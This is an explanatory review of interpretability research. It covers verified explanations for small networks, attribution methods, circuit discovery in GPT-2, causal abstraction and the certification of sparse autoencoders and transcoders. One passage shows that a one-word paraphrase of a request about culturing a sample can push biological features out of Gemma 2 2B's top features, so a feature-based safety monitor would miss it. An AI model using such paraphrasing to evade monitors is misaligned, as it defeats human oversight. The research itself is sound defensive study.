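VeriX, a program built by Wu and colleagues, runs the deletion algorithm with an existing verifier called Marabou. Their digit classifier had only 20 hidden ReLU nodes and was 92% accurate. With a range of 5% of full brightness, an explanation took 175 seconds on average. On a small convolutional network for German road signs, with a range of 0.5%, explanations averaged 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes.

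The explanations for digits included many dark background pixels. To recognise a "2", for instance, the network depends on the pen stroke but also on the pixels on the left and in the middle being dark, since white pixels there could make the digit a "0" or a "3".

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the range over which freed pixels may vary. For one image of a "0", VeriX could free every pixel with a range of 1%, leaving an empty explanation. This means the decision is stable throughout the range, not that the network had no reason for it. When Bassan and colleagues widened the range on their digit network from 0.007 to 0.012, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219, so a small explanation may reflect a small range.

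Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to TaxiNet, where a network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The network receives a picture from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. It has hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU nodes, and its estimates were wrong by 0.82 metres on average. At a range of 5%, the explanations marked the centreline and a more distant line. In some images they also marked a dark area at the bottom, apparently because the network has to detect that the centreline is absent there.

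An engineer could use this to check that the network relies on the taxiway markings. Wu and colleagues also suggest that modest changes, such as differences in brightness due to weather, would not compromise taxiing. The proof doesn't support this, because it covers changes only to pixels outside the explanation, and weather changes the brightness of the centreline too. The proof also limits how far the estimate can move, but not how far it is from the true value. In one image, the network estimated that the aircraft was 1.55 metres from the centreline when it was 1.75 metres away, and a proof would show only that the estimate stays near 1.55.

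Run times rose quickly with the size of the network. On three other TaxiNet networks, at a range of 3%, an explanation took about two minutes with 20 hidden ReLU nodes, more than six with 60, and almost two and a half hours with a small convolutional network. Wu and colleagues could handle larger networks by using a faster, incomplete verifier, but this made the explanations larger, from 181 pixels to 331 on the small digit network.

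### Explanations for larger networks

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running most queries on a smaller, abstract version of the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and replace them with bounds on their values, so the abstract network outputs a range that always contains the true output. If a set of features is sufficient for the abstract network, it is also sufficient for the original.

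A simplified version of the braking network replaces h2 with the range 0 to 0.5, so the output lies between h1 − 0.1 and h1. At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) this is 0.5 to 0.6, which proves that speed and distance are sufficient. At (0.5, 0.35, 0.4), speed and distance are sufficient for the original network if brightness stays below 0.7, but the simplified version gives 0.05 to 0.15, which isn't enough to prove it. The program then runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes, the feature belongs to the explanation. If not, the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time.

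Given enough time, the new method finds the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm. It took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 56% less on road signs, though the road sign explanations still took almost three hours each. With a time limit, the new method produced smaller explanations, because it had freed more pixels when time ran out. On digits, it kept 204 pixels after 100 seconds, compared with 409 for the ordinary method.

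*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that speeds up the search in other ways. It first tries to free large groups of pixels at once, halving a group when the proof fails, and switches to single pixels when large groups stop working. It also reuses the verifier's case splits from the previous query and starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising point found so far. On a road sign network with 100 ReLU nodes, these changes reduced the average time from 688 seconds to 30.

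These savings are not enough for a network with 230,000 ReLU nodes. De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier up to 60 seconds per query, and in four hours per digit it didn't find a single counterexample. Every pixel in the explanation was there because the verifier had run out of time, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. They therefore proposed dividing the pixels into three groups:

- Invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the decision.
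- Counterfactuals, for which it has found a change in the decision.
- Unknowns, for which it ran out of time.

Later queries also let the unknown pixels vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, FaVeX then found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average explanation, in about 74 minutes. De Palma and colleagues regard these pixels as more important, but a counterexample may also depend on changes to unknown pixels. In their nine-feature example, the standard method proves that the eighth feature can vary safely, but the new method labels it a counterfactual because the seventh, an unknown, varies with it.

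The results below are for different networks and ranges, so they show what each method could handle but not which method is best. Ranges are fractions of full brightness.

| Method | Images and network | Range | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Digits, 20 ReLU nodes | 0.05 | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Road signs, small convolutional network | 0.005 | 357 of 1,024 | 14 minutes |
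| Bassan and colleagues | Digits, 1,400 sigmoid nodes | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | Limit of 100 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | Limit of 17 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, 20 ReLU nodes | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, 230,000 ReLU nodes | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLU nodes | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

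An engineer learns little from an explanation that covers over 70% of a photograph, as in the last row. The two largest networks were also easier to verify than most networks of their size, because their developers had trained them for provable robustness. De Palma and colleagues averaged the results for each of the two over only three images, and they describe even these networks as small compared with those used in many real applications.

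Other work from 2026 extends these methods, but scale remains a limit. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, computed with approximate bounds, and measures how far they could be from minimal ones. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses networks that add up separate functions of single inputs, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

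### Regions instead of fixed values

A sufficient explanation fixes some features at their values, so the proof for (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) covers only scenes with a speed of exactly 0.9 and a distance of exactly 0.3. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) look for a more general condition that still guarantees the decision. For the braking network, one such condition is x1 − x2 > 0.2. Brightness can lower y by at most 0.1, so the car brakes on every input that meets this condition. The condition also relates speed to distance, which a list of fixed features cannot do. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, shows that fixed values, intervals and small neighbourhoods around an input are all special cases of such conditions.

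To find a condition, Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. It starts from two statements that cannot both be true:

```
A:  x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.3 and x3 = 0.4
B:  all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network gives y ≤ 0.1
```

A solver proves the contradiction, and the technique uses the proof to derive a third statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and involves only the inputs. One such statement is x1 − x2 > 0.2. The process takes one query, however many features there are.

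Labbaf and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies heart attack risk from 13 medical features using 50 hidden neurons. An explanation took 0.04 seconds and contained 51 inequalities on average. That is too many to read easily, but removing the unnecessary ones left about four and took 17 seconds. For a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, the explanations took about 10 seconds and contained at least 209 inequalities, and attempts to shorten them timed out. The method works better than VeriX on large inputs but worse on deep networks, because its solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

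One explanation linked a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure, with the other features fixed. Labbaf and colleagues cite this as a relation that resembles the real world. But doctors usually consider high blood pressure the danger, so the relation could equally be a quirk of the dataset's 303 patient records. The proof shows that the network follows this relation in the region the explanation covers, but a doctor still has to judge whether the relation makes sense.

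### Scores without a proof

Attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, are much faster than proofs, but their scores don't guarantee anything about other inputs. For braking at (0.5, 0.35, 0.4), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives brightness a score of 0 because h2 is inactive all the way from the baseline to the input. But full brightness would stop the braking, so the deletion algorithm would include brightness in the explanation when run over the full range.

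Some faster methods select a set of features that is supposed to be sufficient, but check it only on samples. Bassan and colleagues tested two of these, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at best 25% of the sets from either method were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gave an early warning that attribution methods can be unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with high scores. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot help anyone debug what the trained network learned. They also compared maps from a network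 trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the weights and the training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. A method can therefore fail the test on one dataset and pass it on another, and passing doesn't show that its maps are correct.

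*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a result that applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

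Completeness alone causes the problem when there is only one input. The models a(x) = x and b(x) = min(3x, 1 − x) both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, so any complete method gives x a score of 0.5 in both. But increasing x slightly from 0.5 raises a and lowers b. Bilodeau and colleagues proved something similar for models with many features. For any score and any behaviour of a feature near the input, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one that has both. Someone who has only the score therefore can't tell such behaviours apart better than by guessing.

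This does not mean the scores for a particular network are always misleading. It also doesn't apply to someone who runs the network on nearby inputs too. A verifier in effect does this for all nearby inputs at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a car has two sensors that report almost the same distance. One network may rely mainly on the first sensor and an equally accurate network on the second, so a faithful ranking changes from one network to the other. A proved explanation can also change after retraining, but it is meant to describe only one network, and the engineer can run the deletion algorithm again on the new one.

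### Wrong decisions and the edge of the range

VeriX explains a decision whether or not the decision is correct. At (0.5, 0.35, 1), for example, the car fails to brake, which violates a specification discussed earlier. If each feature may move by up to 0.02, the highest possible y is 0.19 − 0.096 = 0.094, which is below the threshold. The deletion algorithm can therefore free all three features and return an empty explanation. This proves that the decision is stable within that range, but the decision is still wrong. Detecting the error requires comparing the decision with a specification or with the facts.

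A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its range, and some of the ranges in these experiments are tiny. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels. If full brightness is 1, the range of 0.001 that Bassan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the step between levels. A free pixel therefore can't reach the next level, so the original image is the only ordinary image that the proof covers. Bassan and colleagues chose this range because the network was not very robust.

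Wider ranges help only if they match the changes that occur in use. Fog, rain and a slightly turned camera change many pixels together, including those that the explanation holds fixed. Letting each pixel vary separately also includes patterns that no camera would record, and a counterexample among these can add pixels to the explanation that would never matter on the road. An engineer who wants a proof about fog must first describe how fog changes the image.

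Even with a suitable range, a sufficient explanation does not describe how the network reached its decision, because it is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, the braking network with two copies of h1 has the same sufficient explanations as the original for every input and range. An engineer can look for minimal circuits by applying deletion to internal components instead of inputs, but she first needs candidates for the components that matter.

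## Finding the mechanism behind a decision and testing it

Researchers usually find candidate components by changing values inside a network and watching what happens to the output. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and a metric for how strongly the network shows it.
2. Patch each component with its value from a contrasting input, and record how far the metric moves.
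3. Keep the components that move the metric most, then look for the earlier components that feed them.
4. Run the resulting circuit alone, holding every other component at a neutral value such as its average, and compare the metric with the whole network's.

In the braking network, the behaviour could be braking at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) and the metric could be y. At the contrasting input (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), both hidden nodes are 0 and the car does not brake. Copying h1 from there lowers y from 0.6 to 0, and copying h2 changes nothing, so the candidate circuit is h1 alone. If brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h2 averages 0.125. With h2 fixed at that average, the circuit computes h1 − 0.025, which is never more than 0.075 away from y. But at (0.5, 0.35, 1) the circuit gives 0.125 and brakes, while the network gives 0.05 and does not. Patching could not reveal that brightness matters because the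 two inputs in the search were equally bright.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences that break off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They measured the model's score for the right name, here Mary, minus its score for the wrong one, here John. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. For comparison, they used sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

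GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to another. Patching a head normally changes every later head that reads from it, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which passes the replacement value only along chosen routes. This let them measure a head's direct effect on the output or on one other head. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads in seven classes. The main mechanism has three steps:

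1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Two other classes, previous token heads and induction heads, together do the same job in another way.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

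The last two classes are negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and backup name movers, which normally do little.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these labels separately. To check that the three name movers copy names, they passed names through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five candidates over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They had less evidence for the duplicate token heads and listed further checks they did not have time to run.

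When the researchers replaced the attention heads outside the circuit, it came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. They left in place all the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow each attention layer. The model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the circuit's 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

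Matching the model's performance is a test of faithfulness, but a circuit can pass it while leaving out components that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M. With F as the average metric, the circuit is complete if this difference is small for every choice of K:

```
| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |
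```

The difference was small when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, when they searched for the heads whose removal made it largest. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score would therefore have favored the less complete explanation.

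The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict an error. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should lead to mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the story made the model wrongly prefer "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

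### Replacement networks and attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, possibly because of superposition. Researchers therefore train replacement networks with more readable parts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the two main kinds. With h as a list of activations and f as a much longer list of features, they are:

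```
Features (both):     f = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc)
Sparse autoencoder:  W_dec·f + b_dec ≈ h
Transcoder:          W_dec·f + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)
```

The matrices W and the biases b are learned, and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, so its features describe what a layer contains, while a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of the computation. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises active features, so only a few features are active at a time. For GPT-2, which has 768 activations per word position, both have 24,576 features. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

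The imitation is approximate. Suppose a sparse autoencoder is applied to the layer that stored a pedestrian, a cyclist and a lorry in two values, and uses the same three patterns with no biases. It rebuilds the activations for a lone pedestrian exactly. For a pedestrian and a cyclist together, it activates the right two features, but each at 0.5 instead of 1, so the rebuilt activations are only half of those the network passes to its next layer.

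Ameisen and colleagues (2025) connect transcoder features into an attribution graph, which traces one output back to the input. The nodes include the features that are active on that input, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. To make the replacement match the original on that input, they add an error term e for whatever the transcoder misses:

```
MLP(h) = W_dec·f + b_dec + e
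```

For example, a transcoder with a single feature, surplus speed, could imitate the braking network by predicting that y equals ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) this prediction is exactly right, so the error term is 0. At (0.5, 0.35, 1) the feature contributes 0.15 and the error term −0.1, which add up to the correct y of 0.05. Every number in this graph is correct, but the car fails to brake because of the error term, and the graph doesn't show where that term comes from. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly undermines the goal of reproducing the model's actual mechanism.

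### The state of these methods in 2026

According to Ladner and Althoff, methods that trace circuits in the original model do not yet scale to the most capable language models, so researchers trace them in a model with replacement networks instead. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are publicly available for several open models, often with a catalogue of labels. Ladner and Althoff also cite warnings from 2026 that autoencoders trained on random, untrained models get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models, and that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

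Programs can now do much of the patching, but their results depend on the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a common discovery method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the indirect-object task on variations of the task's sentences. One circuit, which kept 5% of GPT-2's connections, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

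Faithfulness scores can also favour the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method, and sometimes the one with the better faithfulness score performed worse on new prompts. In one set of pairs where this happened, it performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, therefore adds three checks. The circuit should contain the components that people had already identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should not work. Agreement with a published circuit is weaker evidence when the agent is a language model whose training data may describe that circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and lists individual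 heads "reported for GPT-2-small" in earlier work. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues, who did it, were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to prove that a circuit stays faithful over continuous ranges of inputs. Without a proof, an engineer has to rely on experiments, which can mislead her in several ways.

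### When other components compensate

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the metric fell by only 5% because backup name movers took over. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

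McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They distinguished two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is the change in the output when only that component changes and everything else keeps its original value. Its total effect also includes the response of every later component.

The direct and total effects of h1 can differ if the braking network has a backup node. Suppose the network also computes b = ReLU(x1 − x2 − h1) and adds it to y. Normally b is 0, because h1 is at least as large as x1 − x2. At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), if an engineer sets h1 to 0 and holds b at 0, y falls from 0.6 to 0, so the direct effect is 0.6. If she instead lets the network recompute b, b rises to 0.6 and y doesn't change, so the total effect is 0 even though h1 alone produced the original decision.

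McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's total effect with its direct effect on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer's contribution at a time, replacing it with values from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should be at least as large if removing a layer also disrupted later ones. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

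A small drop after ablating a component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because backup components may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to have such backups. An engineer can also measure the component's direct effect and ablate it together with its suspected backups. For an accident investigation, she should report what produced the decision in the intact network separately from what would have taken over after an ablation.

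### Many circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can also pass the same tests equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked how often this happens in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit can do this by computing "A or B" and "A and B", then checking that only the first is true. It can also use a different algorithm, which computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

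The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, meaning ways to assign logic gates to their neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. That makes over 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, and most of them contradict one another. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when their activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

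The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

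All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to larger networks, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should have to show why. They also discuss a more relaxed view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each one lets us predict and control the behaviour. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether a circuit can reproduce the decision, but it is not enough for certifying that an internal value means "surplus speed", because another explanation that passes the same tests may give that value a different meaning.

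### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

Instead of finding a circuit and then interpreting it, an engineer can start with an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction makes this question precise. The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment map φ is a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations h as new coordinates z, some of which stand for one of the algorithm's variables. The interchange test takes two inputs, a base and a source:

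```
z_base = φ(h_base)        z_source = φ(h_source)
z_new  = z_base, with the variable's coordinates taken from z_source
output = the rest of the network, run from φ⁻¹(z_new)
```

The engineer makes the same swap in the algorithm, giving the variable the value it has on the source input. If the algorithm and the network give the same output for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which their outputs agree.

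Suppose the proposed algorithm for the car is "brake when surplus speed exceeds 0.1", φ leaves the activations unchanged, and h1 represents surplus speed. The base input is (0.2, 0.6, 1) and the source input is (0.5, 0.35, 0.4). The swap sets surplus speed to 0.15, so the algorithm brakes. In the network, h1 also becomes 0.15, but h2 keeps its base value of 0.5, so y is 0.05 and the car does not brake. The test correctly rejects the algorithm because it ignores brightness and so gives a different result from the network.

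For larger networks, distributed alignment search trains φ to make the outputs agree. In the method's usual form, φ can only rotate the activations, so each variable corresponds to a few directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method and concludes that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that a suitable φ then exists for every algorithm that solves the network's task, under five assumptions:

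- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, every input produces its own recognisable pattern of activations. A flexible enough φ can in effect memorise these patterns and map each swapped pattern to a point that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The braking network does not meet the second assumption, because scenes with brightness 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same hidden values. Transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it, ignoring rounding.

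Sutter and colleagues found the problem even in networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. With a flexible φ, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. With a linear φ, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model and rose roughly as the model learned the task. The flexible φ failed on test sentences containing names absent from its training data, so testing on new names would have exposed the problem.

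One reply is that restricting φ makes the claim informative again. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some φ can match. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and an arbitrary φ gives little reason to expect that. The paper cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. It does not claim that linear maps are always the right restriction, and other work has found small networks that store information in non-linear ways.

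Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron g that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. Suppose g is −1 for "The man" and 1 for "The woman". Another value, n, makes the next verb "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative, and it is −0.5 for both subjects. Suppose also that φ combines g and n into one direction, at 45 degrees to each. The sum g + n is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so replacing the man's value along this direction with the woman's raises both g and n by 1. That takes n from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "The man are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model does not use gender to choose it.

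The researchers found such features with linear maps in real tasks, including two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient. An engineer can check for this error by ablating the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs. In the example, setting g to 0 would never change the verb.

### Explanations that change with a paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features of replacement networks stay the same when the input is paraphrased. They used five families of language models and three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaces every content word before a chosen target word. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

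For each sentence and layer, they recorded the activations at the target word under all the paraphrases and found the smallest box that contained them. They then searched the box for the point where the set of the 20 most active features changed most. They compared the sets before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of 20 share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

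| Model | Replacement network | Minor, worst layer | Minor, average | Major, worst layer | Major, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
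| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.05 means that about 2 of the 20 features remain. Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, but both come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. The other replacement networks did better. The search also covers every point in the box, including combinations of activations that no actual paraphrase produces, so the table shows the worst cases found near the paraphrases, not the overlap for typical reworded sentences.

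The main example is a request to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" had biological labels, such as "cellular processes & molecular biology". The box came from paraphrases that changed one word, such as "somebody" for "someone". It contained a point where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would miss the request at that point.

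### Certifying a replacement network

Stable features are not enough, because a replacement network that always showed the same features would pass the paraphrase test and explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the replacement follows the model. At a given layer, it is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if, for every h in H:

```
Sparse autoencoder:  largest entry of |h − SAE(h)|       ≤ δ
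Transcoder:          largest entry of |MLP(h) − TC(h)|   ≤ δ
```

Here SAE(h) and TC(h) are the replacement networks' outputs. The transcoder that predicts y from surplus speed alone is δ-equivalent to the braking network for δ = 0.1, because its error is only 0.2·h2, which is at most 0.1. Bounding the two outputs separately would not establish this, because the network's output lies between −0.1 and 1 and the transcoder's between 0 and 1, so those ranges alone allow a difference of up to 1.1. Ladner and Althoff instead have the verifier bound the difference directly. It approximates both computations by linear functions of the same input, subtracts one from the other so that shared parts cancel, and adds a margin for the approximation error.

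The verifier gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower bound. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier certified a δ below 1, which is about as far as the paraphrases moved some of the model's activations. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not only due to the verifier overestimating δ. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger gaps than its autoencoders, since imitating an MLP is harder than reconstructing an input.

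The autoencoders for the other models also became less faithful with depth. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 for major ones. The gap for R1-Distill-Qwen was about ten times Llama's. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the autoencoders at some later layers are arguably too unfaithful for their features to mean much.

They then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified δ by about 90%. It also shortened the explanations from an average of 74 active features to 14, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original sentences. The median certified δ was still large, at about 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 from their centre in any direction. When the researchers used very small boxes of the same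 size for every sentence, extending 0.01 from the centre, retraining worsened the bound from 11 to 30.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the top 20. It calculates the lowest value the feature can take anywhere in the box and checks that fewer than 20 other features can reach that value. Even after retraining, the verifier could prove this for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20. The others may also stay, but an auditor has no guarantee of it.

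Ladner and Althoff think much of this instability may come from GPT-2, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation changes, so an engineer who sees the features shift has to check whether the model's behaviour also shifted before attributing the instability to the replacement network. Even when δ is small, a replacement network may have no feature for something unsafe, and an auditor reading its features would miss it.

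## Proving that a mechanism accounts for the decision

An experiment on a circuit covers only the inputs tested. A verifier can compare a circuit with its network on every input in a range, but an engineer first has to define what counts as agreement.

Suppose she proposes that h1 alone decides whether the car brakes. Her circuit contains only h1, with h2 fixed at 0, so it outputs h1 where the network outputs h1 − 0.2·h2. As with the single-feature transcoder described earlier, its output is never more than 0.1 away from the network's. But at (0.5, 0.35, 1), the circuit outputs 0.15, which makes the car brake, while the network outputs 0.05, which does not. So proving that the two outputs are always close doesn't prove that they always lead to the same decision.

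The decisions differ whenever h1 is above 0.1 but no higher than 0.1 + 0.2·h2. If all inputs are equally likely, this happens on about 2% of them, and a test on 20 random inputs would miss it about two times in three.

A bound on the difference proves that the circuit and the network make the same decision when the circuit's output is far enough from the threshold. If h1 is above 0.2, the network's output must be above 0.1, so both brake. If h1 is 0.1 or less, neither brakes, because the network's output is never higher than the circuit's. The bound leaves only values of h1 between 0.1 and 0.2 unproven. For those, the engineer can use the verifier to check the decision itself, or she can narrow the declared domain. For example, if brightness is limited to 0.5, h2 is always 0 and the circuit matches the network exactly.

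### Guarantees over a range of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, describes two guarantees that a verifier can check for a circuit. Let N(x) be the network's output and C(x | a) the circuit's output when the components outside it have the activations a:

```
Input robustness:     |C(z | a) − N(z)| ≤ δ
                      for every input z in the range, with a fixed

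Patching robustness:  |C(x | a) − N(x)| ≤ δ
                      for every a the network can produce on inputs
                      in the range, with x fixed
```

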